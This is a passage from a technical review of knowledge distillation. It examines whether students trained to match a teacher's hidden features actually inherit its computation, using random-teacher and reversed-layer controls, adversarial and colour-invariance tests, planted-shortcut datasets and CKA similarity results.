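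*It's All in the Head* (2022) uses the teacher's classifier to constrain the student's features during training. It reports that this improves accuracy and makes the student's final features more similar to the teacher's. This similarity shows that the features suit the teacher's classifier, but it is weaker evidence about the layers that produce them.

Chen, Mei and colleagues also extended SimKD so that the student shares more than the last step, by replacing the last one or two of its three main blocks with the teacher's. Accuracy rose from 78.08% to 78.47% with one block replaced and 78.88% with two. But the saving in parameters compared with the teacher fell from 80.5% to 19.2% and 16.0%, respectively, which defeats most of the purpose of distillation.

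## Control experiments with random teachers and mismatched layers

Most of the evidence for feature matching is a rise in accuracy. If accuracy rises because the student learns the teacher's computation, the benefit should disappear when the teacher is untrained or when the student's layers are matched to the teacher's in the wrong order. Several groups have run these controls, and the benefit often remains.

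### Layers in the wrong order

Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, compressed three language models, BERT, BART and T5, from twelve layers to three. (BART and T5 have separate stacks for reading and writing, and the student had three layers in each.) Every student learned from the teacher's outputs, and most also matched its hidden states, in one of four ways:

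- Forward: the student's layers match evenly spaced teacher layers in the usual order.
- Reverse: the student's early layers match the teacher's late ones, and vice versa.
- All to one: every student layer matches the teacher's middle layer.
- Random: the student matches the same teacher layers as in forward matching, but in a shuffled order that stays fixed during training. The scores are averages over five runs.

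The table gives results for students that started with either random weights or weights copied from the teacher. In MNLI, the student decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In DART, it turns structured data into text, and in WMT, it translates English into Romanian. MNLI is scored by accuracy, and the other two by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

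| Matching | MNLI, random start | MNLI, copied | DART, random start | DART, copied | WMT, random start | WMT, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 | 38.76 | 46.32 | 8.02 | 22.36 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 32.64 | 47.94 | 18.13 | 22.65 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 33.12 | 48.45 | 17.15 | 21.57 |
| All to one | 74.0 | 79.4 | 33.86 | 47.10 | 17.16 | 21.89 |
| Random | 71.2 | 79.3 | 32.67 | 48.18 | 16.70 | 22.04 |

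On MNLI with a random start, reverse matching gives about two thirds of the benefit of forward matching, and matching everything to one layer gives more. In reverse matching, the student's first layer learns to produce what the teacher computes near the end, so the student probably can't be following the teacher's steps. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on copying those steps in order.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers doesn't matter much. That is a fair reading of most results for students that started with random weights, but less so for those that started with copied weights. In translation, only forward matching beat no matching, by just 0.29 points. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones, forward matching raised accuracy from 88.7% to 92.3%, while reverse matching raised it only to 89.6%.

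DART with a random start is the only clear case where all four kinds of matching did harm. Yu and colleagues suspect that matching made the student overfit, but they don't test this.

They explain the main result with angles. If hidden states are points in space, arrows can be drawn from the student's state to the teacher's states at two different layers. On MNLI and WMT, the angle between these arrows was mostly acute, so the loss pulls the student in roughly the same direction whichever layer it matches.

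The trouble is that acute angles are easy to get. Suppose the student's state $s$ and the teacher's states $a$ and $b$ are unrelated vectors of the same length. In a space with hundreds of dimensions they will be almost perpendicular, so

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(a-s)\cdot(b-s)}{\lVert a-s\rVert\,\lVert b-s\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{2\lVert s\rVert^2} = \frac12$$

The angle is about 60 degrees even though the two teacher layers have nothing in common, because both pulls include the same term, $-s$, which points away from the student's current position. Neighbouring layers in a transformer do have a lot in common, so the explanation may still be right, but a positive cosine is not enough to show it.

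The results for deeper students also complicate the conclusion. With copied weights and six layers, the student scored 82.1% on MNLI without matching and 83.5% with forward matching. The other three orders gave between 82.1% and 82.3%, so nearly all of the benefit came from matching the layers in forward order. With nine layers, forward matching no longer helped (84.1%, against 84.2% without matching), and reverse matching lowered accuracy to 83.2%. DistilBERT has six layers, so the six-layer result is probably a better guide to practical recipes than the three-layer one.

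An earlier study, *Improving Task-Agnostic BERT Distillation with Layer Mapping Search* (2020), came to the opposite conclusion. Jiao, Chang and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on TinyBERT, used a genetic algorithm to find the best pairing of student and teacher layers. They matched hidden states and attention during general training, before the student learned any particular task. Their four-layer student averaged 72.1 with TinyBERT's evenly spaced layers, 73.4 when only its last layer was matched to the teacher's last, and 74.9 with the best pairing the algorithm found. Among the random pairings in the algorithm's first generation, the best scored 2.5 points higher than the worst.

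These differences are about as large as the ones Yu and colleagues call small, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. The search also kept the layers in order, so it never tried a reversed pairing. Its most interesting result may be that the best pairing matched only two of the student's four layers, the third to the teacher's fifth and the fourth to the teacher's tenth. If the student benefited from following the teacher closely, one would expect matching more layers to help.

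*DistillLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of matching, which converts intermediate hidden states into word predictions before comparing them. Matching five layers improved on output distillation whether they were the first five, the last five or five spread through the network, and spreading them out worked best.

### Teachers trained on the wrong task, or not at all

Even in the wrong order, the teacher's layers contain what it learned in training, so a stricter control is a random teacher, a network that still has its random starting weights. *Learning to Project for Cross-Task Knowledge Distillation* (Auty, Miles and colleagues, 2024) compares a random teacher with three trained ones on depth estimation, the task of judging how far away each point in a photograph is. One of the trained teachers had learned depth estimation, another had learned to outline individual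 objects, and the third had learned to classify images. The student also learned from the correct depths, and matched the teacher's features at the end of its encoder.

Each score below is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Without a teacher, the student scored 0.845, with an uncertainty of 0.007. PKT matches the pattern of similarities between examples, and the projector ensemble is the earlier of the two methods from Chen, Wang and colleagues.

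| Method | Projector | Depth teacher | Object teacher | Classification teacher | Random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitNets | Usual | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.828 |
| FitNets | Inverted | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Attention transfer | Usual | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.857 |
| Attention transfer | Inverted | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| PKT | Usual | 0.854 | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
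| PKT | Inverted | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Projector ensemble | Usual | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.835 |
| Projector ensemble | Inverted | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

With attention transfer, the student gains as much from the random teacher as from the one trained on depth, so the gain doesn't require anything the teacher learned. The gain is small, though, at less than twice the uncertainty in the baseline.

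FitNets with the usual projector behaves quite differently. Its score falls steadily as the teacher's task gets further from the student's, and the random teacher lowers the student's performance, as one would expect if the student were learning something specific from the depth teacher. FitNets also gives the best result in the table. So the random-teacher results don't apply to every matching loss, and one exception is the FitNets loss, which TinyBERT adapted. The student could still be learning useful features rather than the teacher's way of computing them.

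### The inverted projector

The usual projector predicts the teacher's features from the student's, so the student has to hold whatever the teacher holds, useful or not. Auty and colleagues turn this around. Their inverted projector $P$ predicts the student's features from the teacher's, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert S - TP\rVert$$

The projector can now ignore any teacher features that don't help with the student's task. This is useful when the teacher's task is different, but it makes the loss a much weaker test of inheritance. Zero loss means that the student's features can be decoded from the teacher's, but the claim that matters here is that the teacher's can be decoded from the student's. In the toy example, even student A has an inverted loss of zero, because adding half of each teacher unit gives the total. Without a task loss, the student and projector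 could also reach zero loss by both outputting only zeros.

To explain why random teachers help, Auty and colleagues split the loss in two. One can write the student's features as a sum of simple patterns, $S = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered from strongest to weakest by their singular values $\sigma_i$. One can write the projected teacher features $TP$ in the same way, with bars over the symbols. Suppose $TP$ has only $k$ patterns. Grouping the student's first $k$ patterns with the teacher's and applying the triangle inequality gives

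$$\lVert S - TP\rVert \;\le\; \Big\lVert \sum_{i\le k}\big(\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top - \bar\sigma_i \bar u_i \bar v_i^\top\big)\Big\rVert \;+\; \Big\lVert \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top\Big\rVert$$

They call the first term knowledge transfer, because it compares the student's strongest patterns with the teacher's. The second term is spectral regularisation. It depends on the teacher's features only through the number $k$, and it is small when the student's features have little activity outside their $k$ strongest patterns.

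An upper bound alone doesn't show that lowering the loss lowers either term. But the Eckart–Young theorem also sets a lower bound:

$$\lVert S - TP\rVert_F \;\ge\; \Big\lVert \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top\Big\rVert_F$$

The loss can therefore get close to zero only if the student concentrates its features in about $k$ directions, whether or not the teacher's features are meaningful.

The argument matters only if $k$ is small. Auty and colleagues tracked the singular values of the projector during training and found that the inverted projector did drop many directions, especially when the teacher's task was very different from the student's.

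They then removed the teacher and trained with only the second term, which penalises the student's weaker patterns. On ImageNet, this raised DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 72.2% to 74.5%, matching the standard distilled version, which uses a teacher with 84 million parameters. Miles and Mikolajczyk's feature matching did even better, so regularisation probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of feature matching, but it can produce a gain as large as those engineers often credit to a teacher.

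Results on other tasks were mixed. When labelling the objects in photographs pixel by pixel, the student scored 34.6 without a teacher, 36.5 with a teacher trained on the same task and 37.2 with a random one. For turning satellite images into maps, the random teacher made no difference to the main measure of image quality (35.28 against 35.29), while a classification teacher raised it to 36.29. Here the student benefited from something the teacher had learned for another purpose.

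### A student that outgrows a random teacher

In these experiments the student also learned from correct labels, so a random teacher only had to make that learning easier. Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, removed the labels too. The teacher had the same architecture as the student and kept its random weights throughout, and the student was trained only to reproduce the teacher's output on unaltered images. Both networks consisted of an encoder followed by a few more layers, and the loss compared the outputs of those later layers, so the experiment tested a form of output matching, not a hidden-layer loss.

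To measure what the student had learned, they froze its encoder and trained a linear classifier on the features. On CIFAR-10:

| Network | Random teacher (%) | Student (%) | Raw pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 35.50 | 46.02 | 39.02 |
| VGG11 | 36.55 | 51.98 | 39.02 |

Although the student was trained without image labels, its features are much better than the teacher's and better than the raw pixels. They are still poor by ordinary standards. The gain was smaller for vision transformers, at about 2 to 3 points.

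Sarnthein and colleagues tested whether training had simply given the student better starting weights. When they trained the student on random noise instead of images, its features didn't improve. When they trained it on different photographs, the features still worked well on CIFAR-10 (52.45% for VGG11). So the student had learned something about natural images, which it can't have got from the teacher's weights.

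In the main experiment, the student started as an almost exact copy of the teacher, where the loss is already close to its minimum. It then moved away and settled in a local minimum elsewhere. The student improved by becoming less like its teacher, even though the loss rewarded only imitation. Students that started from independent random weights also beat the teacher, but they improved less.

Sarnthein and colleagues suggest that training a student to match a random teacher resembles the early stage of ordinary learning. They removed most of the student's weights, trained the rest on labelled images, and found that the student performed about as well as a network that had started with one or two epochs of ordinary training. A network that started from random weights did much worse.

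### Layer-by-layer matching with an untrained guide

A newer experiment is closer to feature matching. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) took networks badly suited to a task and trained them to match a better-suited "guide" network at many layers at once, using CKA as the matching loss. The guide had either trained or random weights.

| Student and task | Guide | No guide | Trained guide | Random guide |
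|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected network, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.65 | 7.50 | 13.10 |
| Wide fully connected network, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 34.09 | 43.01 | 39.47 |
| Deep convolutional network, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.02 | 78.91 | 68.17 |
| Recurrent network, copying a sequence | Transformer | 14.35 | 23.27 | 42.56 |
| Transformer, odd or even number of ones | Recurrent network | 71.98 | 78.49 | 70.38 |
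| Recurrent network, language modelling (lower is better) | Transformer | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 |

In the ImageNet figures, an answer counts as correct if it is among the network's top five guesses. Random guides helped in four of the six cases and beat trained guides in two of those. In the remaining two cases, only a trained guide helped. The guide's training would seem worthless to a researcher who had tried only the sequence-copying task and essential to one who had tried only the deep convolutional network.

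Subramaniam and colleagues think that random guides pass on the built-in tendencies of their architecture. Unlike a fully connected network, a convolutional network treats nearby pixels together even before training. They also found that the random guides were usually easier to match. When they disconnected the guide after 150 training steps, the deep fully connected student still avoided the overfitting it had suffered from before. The student had very little time to copy another network's computation, so the guide seems to help here mainly by giving it a better starting point.

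*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), which gradually replaces the parts of one network with parts of another, also reports a 3% improvement from an untrained guide. But it describes ordinary distillation from untrained teachers as weak, so the effect depends on the method.

A random network's features still depend on the image and usually keep similar images close together, so they are a more meaningful target than random numbers. A random projector is an even weaker control than a random teacher. Etcibasi and Cinbis (2026), in *You Don't Need Aligned Representations*, matched students to a trained teacher through fixed random projections, and in some cases improved accuracy considerably over earlier methods. But a random linear map to enough dimensions roughly preserves the similarities between the teacher's features, so the student could still learn what the teacher had learned.

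### Accuracy and resemblance can come apart

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured accuracy and resemblance to the teacher in the same students. In one experiment, the teacher was NanoGPT, a small language model that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare, and students were trained to match its features after the fourth block of layers. Control students were trained the same way, but with an uninformative target instead of the teacher's.

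The most accurate students were controls, which got 57.8% of letters correct and chose a different letter from the teacher 25.3% of the time. The students matched most strongly to the real teacher disagreed with it less often, 24.1% of the time, but got only 57.0% correct. An independent NanoGPT got 57.4% correct and disagreed with the teacher 24.6% of the time. These last two figures come from the paper's main NanoGPT experiment, because the baseline printed next to these results appears to belong to a smaller network. Compared with the independent NanoGPT, the controls were more accurate without agreeing more with the teacher, while the matched students agreed with it slightly more but were no more accurate.

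Matching the fifth block instead reduced disagreement to 20.4% and raised accuracy to 57.6%, so agreement and accuracy can also improve together. Mason-Williams and colleagues count this as transfer of the teacher's function, but it is measured on outputs and doesn't show which components produce them.

Output distillation gives similarly mixed results. With a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the best control beat the real teacher on Tiny ImageNet (51.2% against 50.4%) but lost to it on ImageNet (68.4% against 70.3%). *Label Smoothing in Disguise?* (2026) reports that, in Bangla question answering, a teacher scoring 0.291 lower on a word-overlap measure made its students only 0.002 to 0.009 worse. That was a single run, but it fits the idea that distillation was mostly regularising the students.

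Higher accuracy is weak evidence that a student computes like its teacher, because students often improve even with reversed layers, random teachers or no teacher. The FitNets results on depth and the six-layer results on MNLI are better evidence that a student learned something from its particular teacher, because using the wrong teacher or the wrong layer order removed the benefit.

These results don't rule out a shared mechanism. A forward-matched student might compute like its teacher while a reverse-matched one reaches nearly the same accuracy in another way. Testing this would require ablating or patching corresponding components in both students and comparing the effects with those in the teacher, which none of these experiments did. *Circuit Distillation* comes closer to this, with a control that uses randomly chosen attention heads.

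## Behavioural tests of what the student inherits

Comparing the internals of two networks requires their activations and some idea of which parts correspond, but testing how they respond to unusual inputs requires neither. The student that copied $x_3$ agreed with its XOR teacher on all four training inputs but disagreed on a new one, (0, 1, 0). For real networks, the new inputs might be sketches, photographs with altered colours or images designed to fool the teacher. Two networks that respond alike to many such changes probably rely on similar properties of the input.

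### Choosing a baseline

Two networks can also agree just because both are right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three unrelated models with test accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of images, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. A distilled student's agreement with its teacher therefore means little until we compare it with that of an independent student, which has the same architecture but was trained without a teacher. Stanton and colleagues also use a stricter control, a student distilled from a different teacher, which gets any general benefit of distillation, such as regularisation, but nothing specific to the original teacher.

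By this standard, output distillation did poorly. On CIFAR-100, students of a five-network ensemble gave the teacher's answer on 84.5% of test images with a standard recipe and 86% with the best data augmentation. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much. Lack of capacity wasn't the main reason, because even when a student could copy its teacher exactly, training may not get it to do so. A ResNet-20 that learned from another ResNet-20 agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 epochs, and on 83.3% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% only if its starting weights were a mixture in which the teacher's final weights made up at least 37.5%. With 25% or less, training got stuck in a worse solution.

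Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found a pattern in these disagreements: when the teacher is unsure of an image, the student is usually even less sure. In most of their language tasks, the student is even more confident where the teacher is confident. They attribute these deviations to distillation exaggerating gradient descent's tendency to learn the strongest directions in the data first. This exaggeration regularises the student, which helps explain how it can differ from its teacher and still be more accurate.

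More recent results on agreement and performance are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures agreement relative to a student trained on labels with the same amount of data. It finds that agreement rises with the benefit of distillation but never reaches 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between agreement and performance, and a negative one on two sets of maths problems.

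### Attacks, colours and unfamiliar images

Ordinary test images may reveal little about what a student inherits, because good classifiers already agree on most of them. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for inheritance elsewhere. They trained students on the correct labels plus one of three signals: the teacher's outputs, hints (the FitNets loss, usually at a middle layer) or the contrastive loss at the penultimate layer. Most of their experiments use ImageNet and average two runs.

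The first test compared localisation using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that support a classifier's answer. For each of 5,000 test images, the test checked whether the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's or to the independent student's. By chance, each would be closer half the time. The output and contrastive students' maps were closer clearly more than half the time, and the hint students' maps slightly more than half.

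Ojha and colleagues next tested the students on adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes that make a particular network give the wrong answer. They computed the changes from the teacher's gradients and kept the images that fooled the teacher. The table gives the percentage of these images that fooled each student.

| Teacher → student | Independent | Output | Hints | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
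| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19 → VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19 → ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| Vision transformer → ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG19 → VGG11, attacks on an unrelated ResNet18 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

With a convolutional teacher, all the distilled students share more of the teacher's weaknesses than the independent student does. In the control (last row), attacks made against an unrelated network fool all the VGG11 students about equally often, so distillation hasn't simply made them easier to fool.

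Ojha and colleagues also selected distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one. Adversarial images made to fool the teacher still fooled these students more often than they fooled the independent one. So a student can inherit something from its teacher without becoming more accurate, which is the reverse of what happened with random teachers.

The best-controlled experiment concerns colour. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet50 teacher on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore these changes. The ResNet18 students never saw altered images. Afterwards, the researchers measured how often each network gave the same answer for an image and its recoloured copy. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had no colour training:

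| Student | Colour-trained teacher (%) | Ordinary teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Output distillation | 82.1 | 74.0 |
| Hints | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Contrastive | 79.5 | 71.3 |

Output distillation closed about half of the gap between the independent student and the teacher. Most of this gain depended on the teacher's colour training, since distilling from the ordinary teacher produced a much smaller gain. Training on artificially softened labels without a teacher also made only a slight difference. The hint student gained almost nothing from either teacher.

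Ojha and colleagues then compared a VGG19 teacher with ResNet18 students on five types of image that neither had trained on. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the independent student agreed with the teacher 75.6% of the time and the distilled students only slightly more, between 76.5% and 78.4%, much as Stanton and colleagues would predict. On sketches, agreement rose from 33.6% for the independent student to 37.6% for the output student, 37.2% for the hint student and 40.5% for the contrastive student. The largest change was on another of the five types, where agreement rose from 12.8% to 31.3% for the output student and 37.8% for the contrastive student, but fell to 10.0% for the hint student. These comparisons didn't include a student distilled from a different teacher, so some of the increase may come from distilled students handling unfamiliar images better in general.

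### Why the position of the hint matters

Hints also failed to transfer the teacher's invariance to cropping and shifting. They had little effect on shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests a different class. Training on the outputs of a teacher with a shape bias of 0.81 raised the student's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.50, but lowered its accuracy by almost nine points. Hints raised the student's shape bias only to 0.24.

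When Ojha and colleagues moved the hint through seven positions, from an early layer to the logits, the student became less sensitive to colour as the hint got deeper. They suspect that a hint in the middle leaves the rest of the student free to compute differently, like student B, which contained the right subtotal but didn't use it. But the teacher's middle layer may still be sensitive to colour, in which case even a perfect match there wouldn't pass on any invariance. Measuring the teacher's sensitivity at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations. The trend also doesn't show that matching deep features is better than output distillation, because a hint at the logits is a form of output matching.

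On adversarial images, by contrast, hints had the largest effect of the three methods, both for VGG19 and VGG11 and on CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet teacher and a ShuffleNet student. In the CIFAR-100 test, images made to fool the teacher also fooled the student 31.2% of the time without distillation, 48.6% with outputs and 62.6% with hints. This may be because an attack has to pass through the early layers, which a hint constrains directly, while colour invariance may depend more on later layers.

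Hints also did well in a small network for handwritten digits. The teacher had learned from plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students saw only the plain ones:

| Student | Accuracy, coloured backgrounds (%) | Accuracy, photographs (%) | Boundary similarity, coloured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72.9 | 56.1 | 0.42 |
| Output distillation | 91.8 | 67.9 | 0.67 |
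| Hints | 97.1 | 64.1 | 0.80 |
| Contrastive | 84.0 | 60.4 | 0.47 |

Ojha and colleagues compute boundary similarity by choosing three images, taking the plane of blended images through them and measuring how much the two networks' answers overlap across it. They average the score over 50 such planes. The hint student comes closest to the teacher, probably because the hint covers much more of this network. It acts on the second of two convolutional layers, and only two more layers with weights follow. The teacher and student also have the same architecture. This result is the study's best evidence that matching hidden features can transfer behaviour outside the training data better than matching outputs does.

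Ojha and colleagues explain the success of output distillation with a linear example. Labels only tell a classifier which side of its boundary each example belongs on, and many boundaries satisfy that. The teacher's logits also carry the distance from the boundary. For a linear classifier with $m$ inputs, the student has to satisfy

$$w_s^\top x_i + b_s = w_t^\top x_i + b_t$$

for every training example $x_i$. There are $m$ weights and one constant to find, so $m+1$ suitably varied examples determine them all. The student then copies the teacher everywhere, including on inputs it has never seen. In a deeper network, even perfect agreement everywhere would fix only the overall function.

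### Planted shortcuts

It is hard to tell which properties of a photograph a network relies on, because so many of them vary together. Wu and colleagues, who define mechanisms by behaviour, avoided this problem by building images from known parts. They describe each image $x = g(z)$ by a list of underlying factors $z$, such as shape and background. A model $f$ uses the set of factors $I$ on that image if

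$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

A set of factors qualifies if the model's output stays the same however the factors outside the set change. The full list of factors always qualifies, so the interesting sets are the small ones.

Wu and colleagues' Dominoes dataset joins a CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of a piece of clothing. The clothing can reveal the photograph's class, and so can the position of a box of random pixels. The photograph and these two added cues form seven possible combinations, and the researchers trained ResNet-18 teachers and students on all 49 pairings of those combinations. Students learned only from the teacher, without labels. The researchers then tested the students with each combination of cues.

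With output distillation, students showed simplicity bias, a preference for the easiest cue that works. If the box was informative in both the teacher's and the student's data, students followed it almost perfectly and made little use of the photograph, as their teachers had. Students could also learn the clothing cue when the teacher's data didn't contain it, as long as it was correlated with the box in their own data. A student can therefore give its teacher's answers for a different reason, as the student that copied $x_3$ did.

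Two other losses changed this, though imperfectly. Jacobian matching penalises differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in each pixel. It made students somewhat less likely to pick up cues that only their own data contained. It also brought their output probabilities closer to the teacher's when both had trained on the same combination of cues, but moved them further away when the combinations differed.

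The contrastive loss, the only one of the three that matches hidden features, had a stronger effect. It largely stopped students from using the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. It also produced the smallest KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's. But accuracy was about 40% lower after the same number of epochs, which Wu and colleagues think longer training might fix. KL divergence penalises confident disagreement most, so a student that makes unconfident predictions can score well without using the same cues as the teacher. The contrastive loss also hindered students from learning shortcuts that the teacher's data did contain, so part of its effect may be slower learning in general.

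The second dataset consists of bit strings. A few control bits select one of several stretches of the string, and the label indicates whether that stretch has an odd or even number of ones. A separate pair of bits provides a shortcut that agrees with the label in some or all of the student's examples. The teacher had learned only the hard odd-or-even rule.

When the shortcut worked in every example, the students never learned the hard rule, even though their teacher used only that rule. They always learned it if the shortcut failed in some examples, but they took longer when the shortcut worked more often. Jacobian matching helped them learn the rule faster.

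### Newer tests under distribution shift

A hidden layer might contain more information about the teacher than its outputs do, because its features also vary between images of the same class. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) tested this with a planted shortcut. The study used ImageNet teachers to train students to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. In the affected training images, a handwritten digit in one corner identified the species. In the test images, the digits were random. Random guessing would score 20%.

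| Teacher → student | Training images with digits | Output only | Attention transfer | VID | VkD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | None | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | All | 45.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | None | 90.0 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | All | 32.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
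| Vision transformer → EfficientFormerV2 | None | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Vision transformer → EfficientFormerV2 | All | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent. VID increases the mutual information between the teacher's and student's layers, and VkD matches those layers through an orthogonal projector, which can rotate features but not stretch them. VID, VkD and attention transfer helped the smaller ResNet18 resist the shortcut. When every training image had a digit, they gave little or no protection in the other pairs, where the student's design was less like the teacher's. The teachers scored at least 97%, so these students can't have been using their teachers' cues.

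SubDistill, an earlier method from Chormai and colleagues, did far better. At each of four layers, it estimates how sensitive the bird predictions are to each of the teacher's activations and selects a small set of relevant directions $U$. The loss is

$$\lVert V(s-\bar s) - U^\top(t-\bar t)\rVert^2$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are the average features and $V$ is an orthogonal projector for the student. SubDistill then divides this loss by the size of the teacher's part. So unlike an ordinary squared-error loss, which favours high-variance directions, SubDistill favours those that affect the teacher's answer. Since VkD also has an orthogonal projector, the choice of directions is a likely reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from the scaling.

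Chormai and colleagues also covered up parts of each test image, replaced the digits and recorded how the predictions changed. Of the three ResNet18 students they examined after training with digits on every image, only the SubDistill student's responses to these changes correlated positively with the teacher's. This correlation is more direct evidence of shared cues than accuracy is. But the study has no student trained independently of the teacher, so it compares distillation methods without showing how much any of them adds to ordinary training. The researchers also tuned every method on images with random digits, which an engineer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do.

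Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) report a similar benefit for medical images in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. Their teacher learns from a small set of images without the shortcut, and the student learns from a large set that contains it. They attach a simple classifier to each of several layers in both networks and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at those layers. This reduced the use of shortcuts more than distilling the final layer alone. Matching the probabilities constrains what can be read about the diagnosis at each of these layers, but the student remains free to represent everything else differently from the teacher.

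Feature matching makes very little difference to how well students handle ordinary image damage, such as noise or blur. Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, tested six pairs of networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Output distillation lowered the error score by between 0.8 and 2.2 points compared with training on labels. FitNets students scored 0.1 or 0.2 points lower than output-distilled ones, and contrastive students did better in two pairs and worse in four. These scores measure errors, not agreement with the teacher, so two students with equal scores could still fail on different images.

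*A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (Balachandran and Prashant, 2026) added feature losses to output distillation and compared each student with one trained identically but without them, using undamaged CIFAR-100 images. With attention transfer, the student's deepest activity map was closer to the teacher's than the output-only student's was on all 2,025 images compared. Yet over three runs, students of that design were 0.24 points less accurate with attention transfer than with output distillation alone. The FitNets feature loss lowered accuracy in all 15 runs that used it.

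In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested output distillation in language and vision models, using teachers trained with methods for avoiding shortcuts. The distilled students often relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. On data where the shortcuts fail, they did about as well as students trained with the same methods but without a teacher. This result looks less favourable to distillation than the colour experiment, but the baseline was stronger. The independent students here were trained to avoid shortcuts, whereas those of Ojha and colleagues had no training with altered colours, so the distilled students in that experiment had more to inherit.

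### The same behaviour by different routes

Ojha and colleagues suspected that students also become like their teachers internally. They used CKA on 100 ImageNet images to compare seven pairs of corresponding layers. With a ResNet50 teacher and a ResNet18 student, distillation made these layers more similar than in an independent student. Output distillation raised the similarity more than hints did, although its loss does not include hidden layers. With a transformer teacher and a ResNet18 student, output distillation hardly changed the similarity except at the output itself. The student still became more accurate, but picked up little of the teacher's other behaviour.

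In these experiments, students with representations more similar to the teacher's also tend to inherit more of its behaviour, but not always. Stanton and colleagues started one group of ResNet-20 students from the weights their teachers had before training, and another from fresh random weights. Average CKA with the teacher was slightly higher in the first group at all three stages of the network (0.951 against 0.939 at the first stage, for example). Both groups agreed with the teacher's answers about 77% of the time. The differences in CKA are small compared with the variation between runs, but any extra similarity had no visible effect on behaviour.

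Networks can also behave the same way but compute differently, as the two XOR circuits do. Suppose a teacher ignores colour because its first layer turns every image into shades of grey. A student might instead have separate detectors for red, green and blue versions of each shape and combine them near the output. Both would give the same answers when the colours change. Ablating the student's detectors for red shapes would make it fail on red objects only. No ablation after the teacher's first layer could do this, because that layer has already removed the colour. Changing the input can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input, so Wu and colleagues suggest looking for the circuits behind each mechanism.

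## What happens when a similarity score is the training target

Similarity scores such as CKA compare hidden layers directly, but researchers have mostly used them on separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks with different random starting weights approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. For 96% of layers, CKA was highest with the corresponding layer of the other network, but for small vision transformers the figure was only 35%.

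Those networks were not trained to agree, so their agreement was evidence that the same data and task had shaped them in similar ways. A feature-matched student, however, is trained to agree with its teacher, and some methods reward CKA itself. Subramaniam and colleagues did this with their guide networks, and *Circuit Distillation* does it with circuit components.

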